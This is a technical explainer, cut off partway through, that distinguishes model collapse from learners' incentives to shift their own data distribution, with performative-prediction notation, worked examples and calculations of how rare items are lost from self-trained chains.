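# Model collapse and incentives to shape future data: how to tell the two problems apart

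## What the two problems are and why they are confused

Model collapse and incentives for distributional shift are problems that can arise in a feedback loop, where a machine-learning system's outputs affect the data that it or its successor later trains on. In model collapse, successive models get worse because each one learns from an imperfect sample of the previous one's output. An incentive for distributional shift exists when the training process favours outputs that make later data easier to predict or later users easier to satisfy.

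Collapse is easiest to see in a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted a lot of machine-written text online, and developers scrape the web for text to train their next models. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in 10,000, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If the next model trains on 10,000 sentences written by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text will then never write it, and no later model in the chain can recover it from that source. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, describes the process similarly in Communications of the ACM, but thinks some news coverage has exaggerated how imminent the danger is. Scimex's *Using AI to train AI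 could cause them to collapse* describes a laboratory experiment in which the starting text was about medieval architecture and the ninth generation of the model produced a list of jackrabbits.

The standard example of the incentive problem is a news site's recommender, from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts what readers will click. Suppose half the readers click on politics 90% of the time, and the other half split their clicks evenly between politics and sport. The best guess is "politics" for everyone, which is right 70% of the time. If the second group leaves, perhaps because the site keeps showing them articles they dislike, the same guess is right 90% of the time, only because the remaining readers are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues write that "the algorithm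 changed the task rather than solving it as intended". People, not models, wrote every article and made every click.

### Terms

A data distribution describes which examples turn up and how often. For the recommender, an example pairs an input *x* (a reader) with a target *y* (the article that reader clicks), and the distribution gives the probability of each pair. A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, and a reward is a number that measures how good its result is. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average loss or raise the reward.

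Much of the theory behind training assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If so, a model can lower its loss only by predicting better, because nothing it does can affect which examples come next. Distributional shift is a change in that distribution over time. It has two common kinds, and the recommender can cause both. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, P(*x*), as when sport readers leave. Concept shift is a change in the link from reader to click, P(*y*|*x*), as when the readers stay but their tastes change. Krueger and colleagues give a plausible way for concept shift to happen: seeing a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate, which presumably makes them more interested in such stories later.

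Much distribution shift has nothing to do with the model. For example, a crash predictor trained on summer driving will do badly on snowy roads. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) calls shift from outside exogenous and shift caused by deploying the model endogenous, and points out that real systems rarely have only one of them. A recommender's audience changes in response to its recommendations, but also because of elections and school holidays.

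### Auto-induced distributional shift

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is any change in a learner's input distribution that its own outputs cause, whether or not the learner has an incentive to cause the change. ADS can be good or bad. Krueger and colleagues give an example of desirable ADS, a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the crashes it predicted, so its data come to contain fewer crashes, as intended.

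ADS can also do harm without either of the two problems. Krueger and colleagues take a medical case from earlier work, in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital treated them less aggressively because of that prediction, it would be misusing a correlation and would change its own future data for the worse. The case involves no model-written text, and the model is not rewarded for the change.

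Model collapse belongs to this wide class if a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, counts as a single learner. It can happen without any reward for changing the data. At each step, the developer fits a model to a dataset in the ordinary way and treats that dataset as given. Collapse occurs because each model fails to capture some of what is in its training data, and these errors accumulate along the chain.

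Model collapse occurs when models train on earlier models' output with finite samples and imperfect fitting. Training on that output does not cause collapse by itself. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) works out what happens when a language model trains only on its predecessor's output, with unlimited data and a perfect fit. The best prediction is then exactly the distribution of the training data, so each new model equals the old one. The models don't degrade, but they don't improve either, so a bad first model is never corrected.

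The incentive problem belongs to the class for a different reason, and it doesn't require model-written text. An incentive is present when some behaviour would improve measured performance, and here that behaviour is changing the data. The University of Cambridge's notice of a 2019 talk on an early version of Krueger and colleagues' work gives the example of a system that predicts when a person wants coffee. The system learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, then learns to wake them when they try to sleep in. Waking them makes the prediction come true, and the only data involved are the person's habits.

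An incentive can be present and still have no effect. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the learning process would not learn the behaviour it favours, and revealed when it would. A recommender that learns only from whether its latest guess was right is not rewarded for making its audience more predictable next month, so that incentive may stay hidden. The distinction does not apply to model collapse, which does not depend on the learner discovering an incentive.

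### Why people mix them up

A diagram of either problem would show an arrow from the model's outputs back to its inputs. The two problems can also change the data in similar ways. The language model loses rare facts, the news site loses its less predictable readers, and in both cases this year's data is less varied than last year's.

Narrower data are weak evidence for either diagnosis, because other processes can also narrow data. In disparity amplification, which Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) list in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, a model serves some group badly, members of the group stop using it, and the next dataset contains fewer of them. This can happen without any model-written text, and even when losing those users doesn't improve the model's score. Narrowing is also weak evidence in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news site. The site's audience typically shrank to a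 single type of reader, but the simulation's rules make the audience drift in response to recommendations whatever the training method. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a change of method made the drift faster or larger.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion, largely because of its history. Hardt traces the idea that a forecast can alter what it forecasts to economists writing in 1928. In machine learning, the incentive problem had a name before the term ADS existed. In a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues wrote of a "hidden incentive for a learner to cause distributional shift". Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020) then gave a name to predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict, such as traffic forecasts that reroute traffic. The term ADS followed later that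 year.

The term "model collapse" appeared in 2023 and became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Its meaning is still unsettled. Schaeffer and colleagues complain in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that researchers can look at the same results and disagree on whether collapse occurred. Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) used another phrase for models whose recorded outputs later become training data.

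Some researchers have deliberately merged the two vocabularies. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot coined "model-induced distribution shift" to cover both model collapse in generative models and performative prediction in classifiers. Shumailov and Papernot also worked on the *Nature* paper, so they knew model collapse well. The three classify cases by what the model does and how the data change as a result, not by whether training rewards the change. This suits their purpose of tracking harm to minority groups when several loops run at once. Hardt likewise treats language-model data loops as an instance of performativity, with real data as the stable element and synthetic data as the model's influence. This is also a sound way to study retraining, but each new model takes the latest data as given, so the approach doesn't address whether training rewards a model for changing the data.

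### Three uses of one term

ADS has had at least three meanings in print, and the paper that coined the term uses two of them. In their introduction, Krueger and colleagues say a recommender can score better by predicting better or by changing its users so that prediction gets easier. They call the second ADS. Two pages later they define ADS as distributional shift that an algorithm's behaviour causes, without mentioning easier predictions. The collision alert fits only this later definition.

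The second use comes from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarise whole novels by cutting each book into chunks, summarising the chunks, joining those summaries and summarising the result, up to a summary of the whole book. Most of the model's inputs above the lowest level are therefore summaries that a model wrote. After each round of training the new model writes somewhat different summaries from the model that supplied its training inputs, so when it works through a book by itself it receives inputs unlike those it trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift and cite the 2020 paper. (Jan Leike is an author of both.)

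The problem in that set-up was a mismatch, caused by the model's own outputs, between the inputs it was trained on and the inputs it worked with. The model had no incentive to steer, at least by design. Each summarising task was a separate episode and no reward passed between tasks, so the model gained nothing by writing a chunk summary that would be easy to condense further up. The problem was not collapse either, because human labellers wrote demonstrations and compared outputs throughout. More training on the lowest level generally led to better-rated summaries one level up, although the team did not measure the shift systematically. Their remedy was to train the early, low-level tasks first.

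The third comes from *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The survey contrasts ADS with goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal once its data change. It first describes ADS as a system altering the data distribution "in pursuit of reward". A page later, it describes ADS without mentioning reward, as agents influencing their environment and so altering the data it generates.

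The choice of definition decides which systems count:

| System | Any shift the learner causes | Shift that makes prediction easier | Shift in pursuit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of language models losing rare facts | Yes | Not the point | No |
| Recommender trained to keep predictable readers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book summariser receiving its own summaries | Yes | No | No |
| Collision alert trained only to predict crashes | Yes | No | No |

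A reader who applied the survey's first definition to the OpenAI paper would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had reported a model manipulating its inputs for reward. The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous in practice. An engineer who knows ADS as a mismatch between training and use may hear that a recommender "has ADS" and try to fix it with more varied training data, which leaves any reward for steering in place. The wide definition avoids both mistakes because it requires only that the learner shifted the distribution of its data, for whatever reason.

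### What to ask about a real system

The first question is whether a system's output affects its later input, because neither problem is possible otherwise. The effect may be direct, as when a developer trains on generated text, or it may come through people, as when a ranking affects which articles readers see and therefore what they click. If there is no such effect, falling quality has some other cause, such as a change in the outside world.

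If there is a route, the next question is whether quality falls on outside data, meaning data newly drawn from the original source that no model in the loop has generated or influenced. Scores from inside the loop cannot answer this. The news site's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% on the readers who remained, but it would still be 70% on a fresh sample of the original readership. Averages can also mislead. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text showed growing demographic disparities even as their perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved. The outside data therefore need to cover rare cases and smaller groups, and their scores need to be examined separately.

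The last question is whether anything in training rewards the change. The other two answers don't settle this, because quality can fall without such a reward, and the reward can exist while every quality score looks healthy. Answering it means checking everywhere that results from later steps affect what the system learns or which version of it survives, not just the stated loss or reward. In Krueger and colleagues' toy environments, short-sighted learners that had ignored the incentive began to act on it when an outer loop was added to the same training. An outer loop is a process that selects or tunes learners by how they perform over time, and it need not be software. A team creates one if it runs several versions of a recommender for a month, each with its own readers, and keeps the version with the best accuracy at the end, even if every version learns only from the current day's clicks.

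## Writing down the loop and separating learning from steering

Writing down the loop makes it easier to see whether anything in training rewards a change in the data. The literature on performative prediction has a compact notation for this that uses a distribution map and a risk.

The distribution map, D(θ), is a function that takes model parameters θ and returns the data distribution that results from deploying the model with those parameters. The relationship is causal, and *Performative Prediction* treats D(θ) as what an experimenter would observe after setting the parameters to θ. This can differ from the data that arrived while θ was running, because outside events also affect the data.

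Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on examples from a distribution D. The model and the distribution are separate arguments, so the notation also covers one model's loss on data that a different model produced.

To write down a real system, an engineer must specify what the team deploys, what counts as one example, how deployment changes the examples, and which loss the team measures. For the news site, θ covers everything that determines the site's predictions and page layout. An example is a reader paired with the article that reader clicks, D(θ) is the distribution of these pairs after readers have responded to the site, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For a chain of language models that each train only on the previous model's text, an example is a passage, and D(θ) is the distribution of passages that model θ generates. The usual loss is the negative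 logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the passage. A system has no loop if D(θ) is the same for every θ.

Usually nobody can write D(θ) as a formula. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems by how much the developer knows about this map. A developer who could simulate it well could retrain as often as they liked without affecting the real world. At the other extreme, the developer has only samples from models already deployed. Even then, the notation is useful because it separates two ways of getting a low loss.

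### Two ways to lower the loss

A deployed model meets the data that its own deployment produces. The loss that matters to its developer is therefore the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Let φ be the model that is running now and θ a candidate to replace it. Adding and subtracting the candidate's loss on the current data gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) calls the mechanism behind the first term "learning" and the mechanism behind the bracket "steering". The learning term measures how well the candidate fits data that already exist. The steering term measures how much the candidate's loss changes when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ). If the steering term is negative, the candidate has a lower loss on the new data than on the old data.

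Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the split is a tautology. It holds for any two models and is useful as bookkeeping. Suppose the news site's new recommender keeps the old guess but drives away the less predictable readers, which cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%. Its error on the old audience is still 30%, so the learning term is 0.30 and the steering term is −0.20, which means all of the improvement comes from steering.

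A negative steering term doesn't show that training rewarded the change. The readers might have left because of a redesign that no learning process influenced. Finding out what training responds to requires checking which way it pushes the parameters.

### The same split in the gradient

Most training works by gradient descent. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and training takes small steps the opposite way. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on example z, and p_θ(z) for the probability density of z under D(θ). The performative risk is the integral of ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) over all examples. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇p_θ equals p_θ ∇log p_θ, both terms can be written as averages over examples from D(θ):

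∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)]

The first part holds the data fixed and lets the model's loss on each example change, while the second holds those losses fixed and lets how often each example appears change. If a small change in θ makes high-loss examples rarer, the second part favours that change, even if the model gets no better at any of them.

A developer can estimate the first part by averaging over the data in hand. Estimating the second part also requires knowing how the density responds to θ, which data from a single deployed model don't show. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) describes this as the typical situation, in which the optimiser has access to the loss but not to the map from θ to the density.

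Ordinary retraining follows only the first part. The developer collects data from the current model θ_t, treats them as fixed, and fits the next model:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_t))

The same is true if the developer takes one gradient step per deployment instead of fitting fully, because that step uses only the average of ∇ℓ.

Leaving out the second part of the gradient can make a learner behave much worse, even though the word "steering" suggests that a learner is safer when it ignores its own influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the outcome averages ε times the forecast θ, and the loss is half the squared error. If ε is 2, people overreact, and each round of retraining doubles the forecast, from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. The first part of the gradient is −θ, which pushes the forecast further from zero. The second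 part is 2θ, so the full gradient is θ, and gradient descent brings the forecast back to zero, where it matches the average outcome.

Developers can estimate the second part. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) retrain as usual for a few deployments and record how the data changes each time the parameters change. They use these differences to estimate how the data responds, then descend the full gradient. Miller and colleagues instead deploy random models first to learn the response, then minimise the performative risk that their estimate predicts. On a simulated credit-scoring task with weak feedback, their method needed a few thousand samples, while a generic search that perturbs the model and measures the result had not fully converged after a million.

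### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that it produces:

θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over θ

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment:

θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ

The optimal model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's and is often lower, but stability is much easier to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can confirm stability with data from one model, by retraining on that data and seeing whether the model changes. Confirming optimality requires knowing how every alternative model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

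Retraining doesn't always reach a stable model. *Performative Prediction* gives a condition under which it does, in terms of three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move. If the parameters change by a distance *r*, the data distribution changes by at most ε*r*. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.)
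- The smoothness, β, limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when an example or the parameters change by one unit.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least upward curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. A larger γ means a more sharply defined minimum.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

In words, the data must respond weakly to the model relative to how sharply the loss curves around the best fit. Moving the deployed parameters by *r* moves the data by at most ε*r*. That changes the gradient by at most βε*r*, which moves the best fit by at most (εβ/γ)*r*. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the parameters closer to the stable point, multiplying their distance from it by at most εβ/γ.

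A biased coin example from the same paper shows this. In one version, the forecast for heads is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher forecast makes heads somewhat more likely. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining moves θ to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the forecast is 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

If the condition fails, retraining may cycle or diverge. A common reason for failure is that outcomes respond abruptly to forecasts. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and cite evidence from Wisconsin that graduation rates jump at the cutoff. In an extreme version, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at or below one half and 0 if it is above. Retraining then makes the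 forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining can settle without it. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on the size of predictions makes least-squares retraining converge even when the model strongly influences outcomes. The resulting model ranks items correctly, but its predictions are not, in general, on the right scale. Farina and Perdomo don't require retraining to settle on a single model. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, choosing at random among the models it produced is stable for any map.

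### A worked example

Suppose a clinic posts one predicted waiting time, θ hours, for all its patients. Waits average 1 hour whatever time it posts, but patients spread out their arrivals more when the posted time is longer, so the variance of the waits is 1 − 0.4θ. The clinic scores its prediction by squared error.

The average squared error of a fixed forecast is its squared distance from the mean plus the variance of the outcome, so

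PR(θ) = (θ − 1)² + 1 − 0.4θ

| Posted wait θ | Error from missing the mean | Variance of waits | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

On any fixed batch of data the best forecast is the mean, so retraining reaches the stable model, θ = 1, in one round and stays there, with a risk of 0.60. The optimum is θ = 1.2, with a risk of 0.56, because the clinic loses 0.04 in accuracy but reduces variance by 0.08. The split into learning and steering terms gives the same figures. With the sign at 1.0, a candidate of 1.2 has a learning term of 0.64, which is 0.04 worse than the current 0.60, and a steering term of −0.08.

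Retraining stops at θ = 1 because it uses only the first part of the gradient, 2(θ − 1), which is zero there. The second part is −0.4 everywhere, so descending the full gradient from θ = 1 would lengthen the posted wait until the two parts cancel at θ = 1.2.

The optimal sign is deliberately wrong by 12 minutes on average. Some patients might welcome steadier waits, but the squared error doesn't measure whether they do. A value of 1.2 would score just as well if the waits became steadier because anxious patients stopped coming.

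The biased coin has the same feature. Its optimum is θ = 1/3, a forecast of 83% for a coin that then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggeration lowers the risk because it makes the coin less random. Miller and colleagues give a version in which the outcome is normally distributed, with mean μ and a standard deviation of ε times the forecast. The stable forecast is μ, and the optimum is μ/(1 + ε²). When μ and ε are both 1, the optimum is half the stable forecast and has half the risk.

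The stable model is still not a safe default. Miller and colleagues also construct a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available. With numbers filled in for their constants, the outcome is 0.75θ and the loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the outcome. Starting from θ = 1, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Each refit lowers the loss on the existing data, but deploying the new model then raises it, from −0.25 to −0.14 after the first round and on towards 0, the maximum. A developer who sees the loss improve in each training run and get worse after each launch may be in a loop like this one, with no collapse and no reward for steering.

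### Where the two problems sit

Model collapse can happen even when the developer follows only the first part of the gradient, because a finite sample and an imperfect fit introduce errors into the estimate of that part. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the loop as alternating between fitting a model and sampling from it, and the sampling makes the sequence of models random.

Sampling error is present in all retraining, but it is especially damaging when a chain of models is trained only on its own output. When ε is comfortably below γ/β, errors fade, and *Performative Prediction* proves that with enough samples per round, retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point and stays there. In the chain, each model would reproduce the last if data were unlimited, as Hardt found, so every model is a stable point. An error that produces a slightly worse model therefore moves the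 chain to a different stable point, and nothing in later rounds moves it back.

In the simplest case, a model consists of a single number, the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and trains on its own samples. With half the squared error as the loss, ε, β and γ are all 1, so the chain is exactly at the boundary where the convergence guarantee stops holding. If the model also estimates the variance, repeated sampling and refitting drive it towards zero, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes.

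The incentive problem concerns the second part of the gradient. At the clinic's stable point that part is −0.4, so posting a longer wait would improve the score. This incentive to steer is hidden because ordinary retraining never acts on it. The problem begins when something in training responds to the second part of the gradient, whether or not anybody computes it.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes two ways for a firm to choose a model. In ex-ante optimisation, the firm fits the model to historical data. In ex-post optimisation, it chooses the model by its results after deployment, using an explicit model of D(θ), randomised experiments or A/B tests, which show different versions to different users. If the clinic had several branches, it could post 1.0 hours in some and 1.2 in others for a month, then keep whichever sign had the lower error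 on patients at the branches that posted it. It would tend to keep 1.2, even if nobody knew that the variance had changed. Most engineers would call this comparison good practice.

How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define performative power as the largest average change in participants' data that the firm could cause with the actions open to it. They prove that a model fitted to historical data has performative risk at most 4*LP* above the optimum, where *P* is that power and *L* is how quickly the loss can change as the data change. A firm with no power over its users' data therefore has nothing to gain from steering. High power doesn't guarantee a gain, since the bound is only an upper limit. The bound also applies only to the firm's gain, which may be small even when the harm to users is large.

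Responding to the second part would not protect a language model from narrowing either, because a model scored on its own outputs can improve its score by writing text that is easier to predict.

### Memory, other learners and the choice of optimiser

A single map D(θ) gives the same data every time the same model is deployed, whatever came before. But the news site's audience this month depends on who left last month. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) replace the map with a transition, d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t), in which the new distribution depends on the previous distribution as well as the model. They look for a stable pair, meaning a distribution that doesn't change when the model is deployed and a model that best fits that distribution.

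Memory can prevent convergence. In one of their examples, the next outcome is 1 plus ε times the last outcome plus ε times the forecast, and the forecast is always the last outcome. With ε = 0.6, each outcome is 1 plus 1.2 times the one before, so the outcomes grow without limit. If only the forecast mattered, the factor would be 0.6 and the outcomes would settle at 2.5. One of their remedies is to retrain only after the data have settled under the current model. Memory also matters for incentives, because a change in the audience may bring a benefit only several steps later. The map itself may also drift for outside reasons, so Lee and Zrnic let it vary with time.

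The people a developer tests a model on may respond to it differently from the wider population. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, give the example of a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. Both groups may change their routes because of the predictions. In the worst case, the test drivers' changes make the predictions come true, while the wider population's changes make them wrong. A team that estimates D(θ) from a pilot should therefore write it down separately for the pilot group and for the whole population.

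With several learners, the data depend on all their parameters. Hardt and colleagues study an idealised market in which many similar firms share the users equally and each one optimises ex post. As the number of firms grows, each has less influence, and a symmetric equilibrium approaches a stable point of the map that a monopolist would face. If the firms colluded, they would choose the monopolist's optimum instead. A firm using the same optimisation method can therefore steer the data a lot or hardly at all, depending on the market. This suggests that a language-model developer who trains on web text from dozens of companies' models has little influence over its own next dataset. That weakens its incentive to steer, but the text is still synthetic, even when it comes from competitors.

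The notation also does not specify which process chooses θ. At the clinic, the fitting procedure stops at 1.0, while the branch comparison, an outer loop, picks 1.2. Management could also change the booking system, which the other two processes cannot change. Saying that "the system" has or lacks an incentive to steer is therefore incomplete. For each process that changes or selects the model, an engineer can write down what it controls and which data it uses to score the options. A process that scores every option on the same existing data can follow only the first part of the gradient. A process responds to both parts if it scores each option on data that arrived after that option went live and that the option could have influenced.

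## How training on model outputs degrades a model

When each model in a chain is fitted to samples from the previous one, the models can degrade even though nothing rewards the change. This is easiest to see with a normal distribution, because its mean and variance describe it completely.

### Fitting a normal distribution to its own samples

Suppose the real data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Draw *n* values, and let the first model be a normal distribution with their mean and variance. Then draw *n* values from that model, fit a second model to them, and repeat, discarding the old values each time.

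The simplest estimate of the variance adds up the squared distances of the values from their own mean and divides by *n*. It comes out slightly too low on average, because the sample's mean sits in the middle of whatever values came up, so they lie closer to it than to the true mean. The expected estimate is (1 − 1/*n*) times the variance of the distribution that produced the values. After *T* rounds, the expected variance is therefore

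(1 − 1/*n*)^*T*

If *n* is 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, and about 37% is left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead removes this bias, so the expected variance stays at 1 however long the chain runs. Most chains narrow anyway. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors is usually less than 1. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The average over all chains stays at 1 only because a few grow much wider. With 100 samples per round, a typical chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds. Dividing by *n*, which adds the bias, leaves about 13%.

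Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 chains with 100 samples per round, a known mean and an unbiased variance estimate. The variance was at or below 0.05 in about 10% of the chains after 100 rounds, and in over 70% after 500. Yet at round 500 the largest variance was above 10,000, and the average squared error was above 12,000. One chain with a variance of 10,000 would add about 10,000 to that average. Xu and colleagues argue that such averages are a poor guide for language models, because a developer usually cares about one chain, not the average of many.

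The mean also drifts, because each round's sample mean differs from the model's mean by a random amount, with variance equal to the model's variance divided by *n*. The next model is centred on that sample mean, and later rounds have no tendency to move the mean back towards 0. If the model's standard deviation stayed at 1, then after 100 rounds of 100 samples each, the mean's displacement would also have a standard deviation of 1, the same as the real data's.

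The mean moves in shorter steps as the variance shrinks. With the divide-by-*n* estimate, its expected squared displacement after *T* rounds, as a fraction of the original variance, is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*T*. This equals the fraction of variance that the models have lost on average. With *n* = 100, after 100 rounds the models retain an average of 37% of the original variance, and the mean's expected squared error equals the other 63%.

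With *n* samples, the expected variance takes about 0.7*n* rounds to halve, which is 69 rounds for 100 samples and roughly 690,000 for a million. Nobody will retrain a model that many times, so this slow narrowing is probably not a practical threat to a model with a large dataset. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, it doesn't happen at all, as in Hardt's result for language models.

### How rare items disappear

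Rare items, like the one-in-10,000 fact described earlier, can vanish much sooner. An item with probability π is missing from a sample of size *n* with probability (1 − π)^*n*. For an item with a probability of 1% and a sample of 100, this is again 0.37. If each dataset completely replaces the last, the loss is permanent.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times and then reweighting it to match the results. There is a 73% chance that at least one face is missing from those rolls and so never comes up again.

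An item that survives one round can still disappear in the next, and often the dataset has only one copy of it. The 1% item has a 63% chance of appearing in the first sample of 100, a 47% chance in the second and about a 16% chance in the tenth. Shumailov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeated sampling eventually leaves a single item with all the probability. Each item's chance of being the survivor equals its original frequency, so the 1% item has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing, and an item that starts at 60% has a 40% chance.

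The risk of losing an item in any one round depends on the expected number of copies in the sample, π*n*. An item with one expected copy goes missing 37% of the time, and an item with five goes missing less than 1% of the time. A larger dataset therefore protects rarer items, but some are usually still too rare to be protected, because any collection of text contains many words and facts that occur only once or twice.

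*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested this calculation on books. Le used a trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from counts of which words followed the previous two. The first model trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later model trained on the same amount of text generated by the model before it. Le then counted how many words outside the book's 1,000 most common remained in the training text. After twelve rounds, that number had fallen to 20% of its starting value.

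A much cruder calculation, which ignores word order and draws words at random according to their frequencies, also gives 20%. For *Moby-Dick*, both figures were 18%. Sampling alone can therefore explain nearly all of the tail loss in these chains. The model's error on human text rose as well. Its perplexity grew by a factor of 7.7 on Darwin and 4.1 on Melville. (A perplexity of 50 means that the model predicts as badly as if it were guessing among 50 equally likely words, so lower is better.)

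### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to finite samples, limited model classes and imperfect training.

A limited model class cannot represent the real distribution, however much data it gets. Suppose the real data form two equal clusters, centred at −3 and 3 and each with variance 1, and the model is a single normal distribution. The best fit has mean 0 and variance 10. Its density at 0 is about 28 times the true density, so the model often generates values that almost never occur in the real data. If this were the only source of error, only the first model would add any, because the second model and every later one could fit the previous model's output perfectly.

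Training is imperfect when the learning procedure misses the best model in the class, for example because the optimiser tends to favour certain solutions. These errors are particularly harmful if they go in the same direction every round. Xu and colleagues consider a procedure that adds 1/√*n* to the estimated mean every round. With 100 samples, this bias is 0.1, the same size as a typical random error in one round. Over 100 rounds, the bias adds up to 10, while the random errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 1.

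Le's second experiment on Darwin shows how much imperfect copying can add to the loss of rare words. It used a small transformer (the kind of neural network behind current language models) that wrote one character at a time. The first model already misspelt most rare words. After six rounds, the training text contained 4% as many rare words as at the start, a larger loss than the trigram model had after twelve rounds.

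A more powerful model may represent the real distribution better, but it may also fit the noise in its sample more closely and pass that noise on, so it is not necessarily safer.

### Sampling that favours likely outputs

In the examples so far, each model produces outputs with the probabilities it has learned. Developers often change these probabilities to get better-looking results, commonly by lowering the temperature, which makes the sampler favour likely words more strongly. When each model trains on the previous model's outputs, this narrows the data even with unlimited samples and a perfect fit.

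Suppose a model has learned to give a rare answer 1% of the time and a common one 99% of the time. At a temperature of 0.8, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/0.8 and rescales them to sum to 1. The rare answer then appears 0.32% of the time. If the next model learns this frequency and samples in the same way, the rare answer's share falls to 0.08%, then to about 0.01% a round later.

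*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same effect in a normal distribution. The sampler multiplies the variance by a factor λ of at most 1 before drawing each new dataset. At λ = 0.9, ten rounds leave at most 35% of the variance on average, about as much as remained after 100 rounds of ordinary sampling error in the first example. A smaller λ also makes the mean drift less in each round, so the outputs stay closer to typical real data, but they are less varied.

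Selecting outputs after generation can have the same effect. Le ran a chain with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and kept only the half of its samples that the model rated most likely. After ten rounds, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. In the trigram chains, the same filter made almost no difference. Le's explanation is that the transformer's ratings separate likely lines from unlikely ones more sharply than the trigram models' ratings do.

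### The first experiments

In the best-known experiment on language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the fine-tuned model each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in the collection and had it generate the next 64. This produced a synthetic dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model, and so on for nine generations. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

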